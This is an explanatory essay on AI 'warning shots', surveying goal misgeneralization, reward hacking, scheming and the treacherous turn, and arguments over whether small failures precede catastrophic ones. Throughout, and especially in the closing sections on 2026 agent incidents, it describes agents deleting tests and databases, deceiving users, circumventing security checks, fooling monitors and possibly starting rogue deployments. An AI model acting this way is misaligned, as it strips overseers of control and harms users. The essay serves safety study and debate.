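# Warning shots from AI systems whose access and autonomy grow step by step

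## What counts as a warning shot when an AI is not hiding anything

In AI safety, a warning shot is a failure of an AI system that reveals a danger while people still have time to prevent a worse one. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with first using the term in the field in 2019. It cites as a precedent the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which changed how the American public saw nuclear risk. Warning shots matter more as developers give AI systems more tools and let them work alone for longer. If a system has learned a wrong goal, it is much better for users to discover this through a small failure, such as a deleted file, than through a catastrophe.

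Their chances depend partly on whether the system is hiding that goal. In the simplest known cases of wrong goals, the system was not hiding anything.

### Wrong goals from correct feedback

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly the right thing, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the usual example, in which designers train an agent (an AI system that takes actions to complete a task) to collect a coin in a video game. The agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, which sits at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and goes to the end of the level. It has learned a proxy goal, "go to the end of the level", which matched the intended goal only in training.

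*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such an agent as one that keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions "yet pursues the wrong goal". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a three-part test for this. In the new setting, the system must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform well. Its behavior must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Goal misgeneralization arises because training selects a version of the network by its score on the training data, and two versions can both score well there but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the network's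 random starting values.

Competence makes this kind of error worse. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had trained beside an expert bot, which visited a set of colored spheres in the right order. They then replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. They designed many of their examples to produce the effect, and they acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often it arises in practice.

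### Affordances and autonomy

The possible consequences of a wrong goal depend on the system's surroundings. A system's affordances are what it can do where people deploy it, given its tools, permissions, network access, budget and time without supervision. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines affordances more narrowly, as the resources within reach, and uses "permissions" for what the system may do with them. For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish one. Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without a human approving its steps.

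Suppose a software company trains an agent to fix bugs flagged by automatic tests. The agent cannot alter the tests during training, so it can clear a warning only by fixing the code, and the engineers reward only genuine fixes. The agent still learns the proxy goal "clear the warnings".

The company first gives the agent read access. The agent reads the code and drafts a repair, which an engineer copies in by hand. The draft would be the same whether the agent aimed to clear the warning or fix the fault, so nobody can tell which goal it has. With write access, the agent can edit any file in the project, including the tests, and when it can't fix a fault, it deletes the test that detects it. An engineer who reads the day's changes can restore the file in a minute. Then the company adds network access and a budget. The agent might now rent machines to run an unreliable test thousands of times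 until it passes, or switch off the error reports that come in from customers. The first would cost the company money, and the second would leave customers with broken programs.

An AI's autonomy can increase even when its access stays the same. An engineer who approves every edit can stop a deletion before it takes effect, but if the engineer only reads a weekly summary, the deletion can stand for days. Some affordances also weaken supervision themselves. In the playbook's examples, an agent with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing, and an agent that can create cloud accounts can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

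Developers have reasons to keep giving AI systems more access and autonomy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Giving an advanced system more affordances and fewer restrictions in this setting may let it do harder work, and may give the developer a considerable competitive advantage.

### Why a schemer suppresses small failures

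The repair agent misbehaves when it gains power, and so does a quite different kind of system that understood all along what its trainers wanted and played along. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A treacherous turn occurs when a system that behaved well while weak turns against its overseers once it is strong enough to succeed.

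The schemer and the repair agent can look the same from outside, with each behaving well until it receives a new permission and then misbehaving. But the schemer noticed earlier chances to misbehave and passed them up, while the repair agent never reasoned about its training and had no way to delete a test until it received write access. The repair agent's misbehavior is a non-deceptive failure because its earlier good behavior did not serve to hide anything.

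Only the schemer has something to lose from a small failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a minor misdeed today is worth 1 to the schemer and a later chance at real power is worth 1,000. If overseers have a one in ten chance of catching the misdeed, and catching it ends the later chance, then misbehaving today gains 1 and loses 100 on average, so the schemer behaves. Carlsmith argues that discovery would greatly harm the schemer's prospects because people could show the case to others as a warning and study in detail how such a system arose. He concludes that schemers might avoid any misbehavior until they are extremely confident of escaping notice.

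The repair agent makes no such calculation. It deletes the test only to clear the warning. Carlsmith argues that a model whose goals stop at the end of the current task will pursue them even if this leads to a negative reward and a modified successor. Such a model will show its "true colors" in the right situation, but people still have to think of that situation and test it. Carlsmith also allows for models that pass every test in training and go wrong later, when new options appear. He worries about them less than about schemers, because they do not manipulate the tests or sabotage safety work in the meantime.

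A system that is not hiding anything may later start to. Even a model that cares only about its present task may fake good behavior if its overseers would otherwise shut it down before it finished. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system with the proxy goal of getting humans to click "merge" on its work. For a long time, the best way to earn clicks is to write useful code. Then the system reads enough to understand that researchers monitor it and would shut it down for catastrophic behavior. From then on, it acts against them only when it is confident they will not notice. Its goal has not changed, but learning about its position has given it a motive for concealment.

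### Rival definitions of a warning shot

People disagree about whether a failure that happens in the open counts as a warning shot. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a useful test case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

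This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. It differs from goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the reward is right, as it was for the coin agent, because the boat's reward was wrong. The boat did not hide its behavior, which OpenAI called "harmless and amusing" in a game but saw as an example of a general problem with rewarding imperfect measures of what people want.

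The boat in the video game was not a warning shot by the standard that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2020. Under that standard, an event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people in governments and AI research who had been skeptical of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). The boat did not do that, and very few events would. COVID-19 probably fails the same test for pandemics that could end civilization, yet AISafety.info offers it as a possible warning shot about biological risk.

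Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the work on goal misgeneralization, sets a lower bar and asks whether an event could create consensus among experts. Shah does not rule out failures that developers catch in the laboratory, and counts the boat as a minor warning shot about wrong reward functions. The boat is a marginal case even by this standard, because an expert who expects advanced AI to come from some other method may learn nothing about advanced AI from watching the boat circle.

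Other definitions require harm. Some participants in the same debate required that a deployed system cause obvious damage in the world, or that there be deaths or losses in the millions of dollars. EA Forum's *Warning shot* has the strictest definition, a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. For lesser events it uses the term "warning sign", which covers anything that raises such concern, even a persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge. The boat is at most a warning sign by these definitions, though the entry notes that people sometimes use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign". Nor was the boat a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because it could not have hurt anyone.

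In an example from AISafety.info, an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards, and its overseers detect the attempt before it does any harm. This is a warning shot in the broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, but not in the narrow sense, which requires something like mass death. Writers switch between the two senses. The essay *Warning shots* first uses the phrase for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and some paragraphs later for "less harmful warning shots" such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

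Incident registers and policy frameworks classify events by still other features. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the boat as an unintentional failure of system safety and as "post-deployment", even though it was an experiment on an internal benchmark. Apollo's playbook uses "deviation" for events that do little harm and are fairly easy to contain. It does not count deviations as loss of control proper but acknowledges that some may be early warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for models that depart so far from their authorized constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the results. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds no operational criteria for deciding when a detected incident should go beyond national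 authorities.

These choices of definition settle part of the argument about the future. A person who counts the boat will say that warning shots began in 2016, while a person who requires mass death will not count it, though the two can agree on all the facts. The loose definition, a failure that reveals a danger in time, has the advantage of leaving open how much harm the event did and whom it convinced.

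### Gwern's circularity objection

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the notion is confused, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot; if it did, people would call it a disaster. But such an event can always also be read as a minor bug that somebody quickly patched. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised only to do so once something convinces them.

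Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users. Everyone knew it could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny, Microsoft patched the behavior, and the public got used to it. Gwern also cites the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, which some people take as proof of how close the world came to nuclear war and others as proof that the system worked.

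The charge of circularity applies mainly to definitions based on whether an event changed people's minds, especially Kokotajlo's. It is a much weaker objection to a definition based on what the event revealed and when, because investigators can establish that while skeptics still dismiss the event. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* takes a similar approach, listing features to look for in advance, such as whether the event comes early enough and whether people can attribute it to AI, and treating an effective response as a separate question. This approach doesn't answer Gwern's other point, that early failures will look clumsy and so be easy to dismiss. That is a prediction about how people behave, and the record can confirm or refute it.

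### From a small failure to a removed cause

For a small failure to prevent a large one, five things have to happen in order. All of them have to happen before the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer correct the outcome. With the repair agent they would run as follows:

1. A small failure occurs. The agent deletes a test before it has the means to do anything worse.
2. Someone notices. An engineer reads the list of changes and sees the missing file.
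3. Someone understands it. The engineer recognizes a wrong goal at work, where a colleague might have seen a stray edit.
4. Someone acts. The company withdraws write access, retrains the agent or stops using it.
5. The action removes the cause. The agent now repairs faults, and has not merely learned to leave test files alone.

The chance that a chain like this holds falls quickly as links are added. If each of five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

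Developers can respond to a warning shot without finding its cause. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and built a new spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, contrasts this with AI developers, who retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare without finding out what caused it. Its example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which persisted in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide and repeated attempts to train it away.

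## Why an unconcealed wrong goal should cause small failures first

The chain starts with a small failure, and researchers disagree about whether to expect one. The best-known disagreement, between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is mostly about AI systems that conceal their goals.

### The treacherous turn and the "sordid stumble"

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which small failures come first but people draw the wrong lesson from them. AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones. Occasionally a truck crashes or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame errors of judgment. As developers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox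 (an isolated computing environment), where its behavior improves as its intelligence grows. The researchers release it, with disastrous results.

In Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn, the early accidents come from incompetence, so they become less common as systems become more intelligent. They give no evidence about what a competent system would aim for. The turn comes when this trend reverses and more intelligence makes the system more dangerous.

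*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the turn into three stages. A weak AI behaves well because it can only do simple tasks, on which its values agree with human ones. At an intermediate level of capability, it realizes that its values differ from human values, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own, and that it can pretend to share theirs in the meantime. At a high level of capability, it takes control.

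Goertzel doubts the middle stage. He holds that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive people about them, a position Baum and colleagues named the "sordid stumble." As they read him, such an AI would do something objectionable before it had learned that people object and how to fake good behavior. People would still be smarter than the AI and would see through its lies.

Goertzel himself argues for something rather different. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he remarks that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated" to support what he calls the Value Learning Thesis. The thesis concerns an AI that has little computing power to spare and that people consistently teach human values through real interactions while its intelligence rises to the human level. Goertzel thinks such an AI will very likely act on human values in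 earnest, because they are so complex that learning to have them is easier than learning to fake them. He published the same thesis in a journal article, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016).

Under this thesis, a well-taught AI will have no bad values to reveal. The thesis offers little help with a system that has already learned a wrong goal from good teaching, as the coin agent did. Goertzel suspected that systems trained purely by reward, like that agent, would be too inefficient to learn human values.

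Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, accepts that nobody can rule out the treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect it to be especially likely. He suggests studying it in AI systems below human level to find out under what conditions agents behave well and then turn treacherous.

Baum and colleagues gave the stumble a weight of 0.9 and the treacherous turn 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognize faces but could not outwit people with elaborate lies. They put the chance that people fail to contain a dangerous AI at 0.6 if Bostrom is right and 0.5 if Goertzel is right, which gives a weighted chance of 0.51. They had low confidence in these numbers and offered them as an illustration. In their model, seeing an AI's bad values early lowers the chance of failure only from 0.6 to 0.5, because containment also depends on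 how fast the AI improves and on what else people do to restrain it.

An AI with a wrong goal might not reveal it through small failures first, even if it skips the stage of pretending. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant and by making money. Its work keeps improving until it becomes intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Until then, it has no harmful plan to hide.

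### Four premises

The argument for early failures therefore has to do more than rule out lying. It needs four premises:

1. The proxy goal differs from the intended goal in many of the situations that the system meets in use.
2. Some of the harmful options that serve the proxy goal need little access.
3. The system takes such an option when it appears and does not wait for a better one.
4. Access grows in steps, with enough time between them for a failure to show.

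If all four conditions hold, the system will probably do something harmful before it can do much harm. The repair agent fits them well, since it deletes a test as soon as it has write access, before the company gives it a budget.

Training makes it less likely that the two goals will often differ, because it tends to remove proxy goals that lead to bad results during training. A system that meets many new situations in its first weeks of use will still soon reveal a difference. But if the goals differ only in a rare situation, such as a financial crisis, users may see years of good behavior before the first failure, which will come when mistakes can do serious harm.

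An AI that aims only to please its sponsor could flatter the sponsor and leave out bad news through a chat window alone. Chatbots' sycophancy is a failure of this kind. For this goal, at least, a small failure is possible long before the AI could implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. This makes Bostrom's sponsor story less convincing, because the story assumes that every harmful option needs a great deal of access or intelligence, and that the wrong goal therefore stays invisible until the system has both.

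The assumption that the system will not wait is easiest to defend when its goal ends with its current task. A system with long-term goals might wait, and even its visible failures might mislead people. Bostrom imagines an AI that does not mind being shut down because it expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way, and the engineers who investigate draw a false lesson and trust the next system more.

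Finally, if access does not grow in steps, the small failure may not have time to occur before a larger one. A company that gives the repair agent write access, network access and a budget on the same afternoon may discover the deleted test and the disabled error reports at the same time.

### A cash register that gives food away

Rohin Shah has imagined an early failure in which a company called Opensoft adapts its language model to take orders and payments in restaurants. Soon after the launch, someone discovers that if a customer tells the system a sad story, such as a breakup after ten years together, it offers sympathy and waives the bill. The company isn't worried at first, because its system normally adapts when people change their behavior and it starts losing money. Two days later the trick still works, and the losses have reached millions of dollars. The company withdraws the system,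 and people take over the cash registers.

The engineers need a few months to find the cause. During training, the system had effectively no control over the price of a meal but some control over the tip. It learned to value tips 100 times as much as other money, because this helped it find behavior that earned tips. Many people who trick it out of a meal feel guilty and leave a much larger tip than usual, so giving away meals scores well by the system's own measure.

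Suppose a meal costs $20, the usual tip is $3, and the system values each dollar of tips 100 times as much as a dollar of sales. An honest sale is then worth 20 + 100 × 3 = 320 to the system. If a guilty customer pays nothing for the meal and tips $6, the result is worth 100 × 6 = 600. Giving the food away is worth more to the system whenever guilt adds more than 20 cents to the tip. This could not show up in training because the price was fixed. A system that overvalued tips and one that valued all money equally would both have tried to raise the tip, the only thing either could change.

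The case meets all four premises. Customers tell cashiers about their troubles every day, so pursuing the proxy goal soon conflicts with the intended goal. Waiving a bill is a modest power, and the system uses it immediately and in front of the customer. The restaurants can also revoke that power. Shah constructed the example to have these features, so it shows how the premises can work together but not how often they do. Shah expected safety researchers to quickly connect the failure with goal misgeneralization.

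### Would every dangerous failure have a weak forerunner?

Shah told his story in answer to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked for concrete examples. Kokotajlo had noticed that many people he respected expected every plausible kind of alignment failure to happen first in a system too weak to do massive damage. He kept imagining AI systems that were either smart enough to conceal their treachery until it was too late or too stupid for the problem to arise. He admitted that plenty of human criminals are neither, but said AI might pass through the human range quickly. He also found it implausible that people would catch all the problems this way, even if they caught some.

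Shah expected critics to object that the cash register is no warning about some danger X that arises only in superintelligent systems. Shah had three possible replies: X may be unlikely, X may arise before superintelligence, or a milder version, X′, may arise earlier, and researchers will see it and extrapolate to X. With the repair agent, X might be an AI disabling a whole company's safety monitoring, and X′ might be an AI deleting a single test.

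The first two of these replies are claims about AI, but the last, extrapolation, depends more on people. Someone has to look at a missing test file and see a threat to the company's safety monitoring. Kokotajlo worried that people would settle for a superficial fix or a false theory, for example that the AI made a mistake because it wasn't smart enough, which is the lesson people draw in Bostrom's story. Kokotajlo also thought that the several months Opensoft's engineers needed could be too long. Shah answered that the cash register was far from human-level AI, and that a few months are a short time at that stage of development.

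In 2019, Shah made a further argument about failures that would end in human extinction. Shah thought such a failure would almost certainly involve deception, because people would switch off an AI that was openly working against them. Shah also thought it would be very surprising if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people in an earlier, less harmful case. Shah allowed one exception, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until they have little say in it, without any system ever deceiving them. This reasoning contributed to Shah's "extremely rough" guess of a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future.

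Kokotajlo then warned that the argument itself could be dangerous. Suppose Opensoft builds a much larger system, and critics warn that it may already be deceptive and capable of taking over the world. The company deploys it anyway, arguing that progress has been gradual and there have been no warning shots, so any problem will be mild. Shah thought this scenario quite likely and would probably make similar arguments in the company's place. But Shah meant these arguments as a starting assumption that specific evidence could overturn, and only as reasons to doubt that the system would cause a catastrophe, not that it would be deceptive.

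The more likely a dangerous system is to produce small failures, the more reassuring their absence is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that safe systems never fail in the relevant way. If a dangerous system would have shown a small failure 90% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If it would have shown one only 10% of the time, because it hides its goal or has not yet had a chance to do harm, the chance falls only to about 9%. Opensoft's reply assumes that a dangerous system would probably have shown small failures, but its critics are warning about systems that probably would not have.

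### Rare failures and the number of runs

A system that conceals nothing can still get through testing without failing if its failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table below illustrates this for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

| Runs | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
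|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A developer will probably miss the failure in 1,000 tests, but it will almost certainly occur by the time customers have run the system 100,000 times. So the first failure is likely to happen during customer use, and its harm will depend on how much access the system has by then.

The formula assumes that each run fails independently and with the same probability, but real failures often have a common trigger. At the extreme, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some event, such as a faulty update, makes every copy of the system fail together. The chance of seeing any failure is then 1 in 10,000 however many copies are running. If the event occurs while 100,000 copies are running, they all fail at once, with no small failure beforehand.

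The formula also counts failures that nobody notices. If people notice only one failure in 100, the rate of noticed failures is one in a million runs, and the chance of noticing at least one in 100,000 runs drops back to 9.5%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce bad behavior, so they estimated an elicitation probability for each query, the chance that the model's response to it shows the behavior. For example, a model may refuse a request the first time and still comply once in a thousand tries. If the queries have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behavior is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query.

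Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will probably include worse queries than any in a small test. To estimate how much worse, the researchers converted each of the ten highest probabilities in the test set into a score, −log(−log p). They plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher, fitted a straight line and extended it. The method rests on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

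In one set of experiments, the team used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making them. They tested between 100 and 1,000 queries and used the results to predict how risky the worst query would be among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test results. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

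Another experiment is closer to the problem of wrong goals. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, to avoid being shut down or to copy itself or important information elsewhere. From a small test, the researchers predicted the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt in a larger set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.05. A developer would most need a forecast for questions on which no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. For those questions, the average error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the simpler method.

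The results make it more plausible that developers could catch some rare failures before release, but they are weaker evidence about agents. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study what happens when the situations change.

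A new permission is such a change. While the repair agent has only read access, its probability of deleting a test is zero, however many times it runs. We can forecast statistically how often a system will take an option it already has, but not what it will do with an option it hasn't been given yet.

### The case for iterative deployment

If tests cannot reveal what a system will do with new access, one response is to grant the access in small amounts and watch. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes this case for "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from their use. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive all at once. On that view, developers could practice for AGI only by treating weak systems with more caution than they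 seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2.

OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety by revealing threats that theoretical work would not uncover. OpenAI also considers the steady growth in models' usefulness an advantage, because people meet new capabilities gradually and society has time to adapt.

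The argument for continuous deployment shares its premises with the argument for early failures, but OpenAI attaches conditions to it. The company calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may restrict the model to trusted users or closed settings, or release tools the model has built rather than the model itself. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* also said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

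OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the approach worked much as intended. An internal model that could work alone for very long periods often kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes found a way around it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user, and the company's existing tests had not predicted the new behavior. OpenAI had limited the model to monitored internal use, so staff saw the behavior and paused access. They turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Then they restored limited access.

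In one incident, the model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a security check. This fits the premise that a system without a hidden plan will misbehave openly. The model's persistence also made it useful for difficult problems, so the failure came with a capability that OpenAI wanted. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught much more of the misbehavior and missed only cases that the company judged minor. OpenAI also observed no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use. However, replaying known incidents cannot show how the model would behave with access it did not have the first time.

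In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticizes OpenAI's 2025 statement for not making clear what it means by "continuous" progress. MIRI also argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving.

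Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He argued that the company's statement subtly favors releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a clean record would be enough to justify extending access further. A repair agent with read access has a clean record, and so does Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI before it thinks of using electrodes.

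## Incidents recorded as AI agents gained autonomy

If systems with wrong goals misbehave openly and early, small failures should have multiplied as AI agents gained access and autonomy. The record up to mid-2026 contains many small failures, but it is harder to establish whether they became more common for a given amount of use, and how many came from wrong goals.

### How long agents can work alone, and how long people let them

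METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was around seven months, according to METR (2026).

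The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

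The tasks also mostly involve software, and models do worse when a task needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

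A time horizon describes what a model can do in a test, but users decide how freely it works in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew much more than the median, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat.

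This growth was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. It also concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models can handle. If so, users could extend an agent's autonomy considerably without a new model.

Experienced users also supervise Claude Code differently. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably sees this as active monitoring, but users often interrupt after the agent has done something wrong.

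### The 44 incidents in METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR compiled the list for an assessment of AI companies in February and March 2026 and adds new cases as it finds them.

The incidents come from three sources. METR observed 18 in its own capability tests. It found another 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and believes most of them happened in real use. Of those 24, 21 come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its new models: 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, seven from the one for Claude Opus 4.7 and one from the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the assessment shared the remaining two incidents anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

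METR rates each incident on two scales, overreach and deception, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

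Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. At the low end, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an effort to shut it down. A grader running on Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. The model therefore graded incidents from its own system card, though only within their tiers.

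In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts and other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. This is encouraging for the second step, that someone notices the failure. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe incidents.

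The agents' motives seem to have been short-term. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knows of no agent that took egregious action to gain long-term power. This fits the premise that a system with short-term goals will not wait for a better opportunity.

### Whether agents could run without permission

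In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined how much damage such agents could do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

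METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or sustained one against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at software work that is easy to check, and much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

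A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models did their hard reasoning in ordinary language, which a monitor can read, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

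These conclusions describe a window in which failures were possible but people could still contain them, and the hope for warning shots depends on such a window. METR expected it to narrow as rogue deployments became substantially more robust within months. By August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure environments.

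The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

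### Deleted databases and an emptied drive

Many failures in ordinary use have been much simpler. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a working product uses. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites this as an incident first reported on the social network X. It attracted so much attention that Replit had to update its agent.

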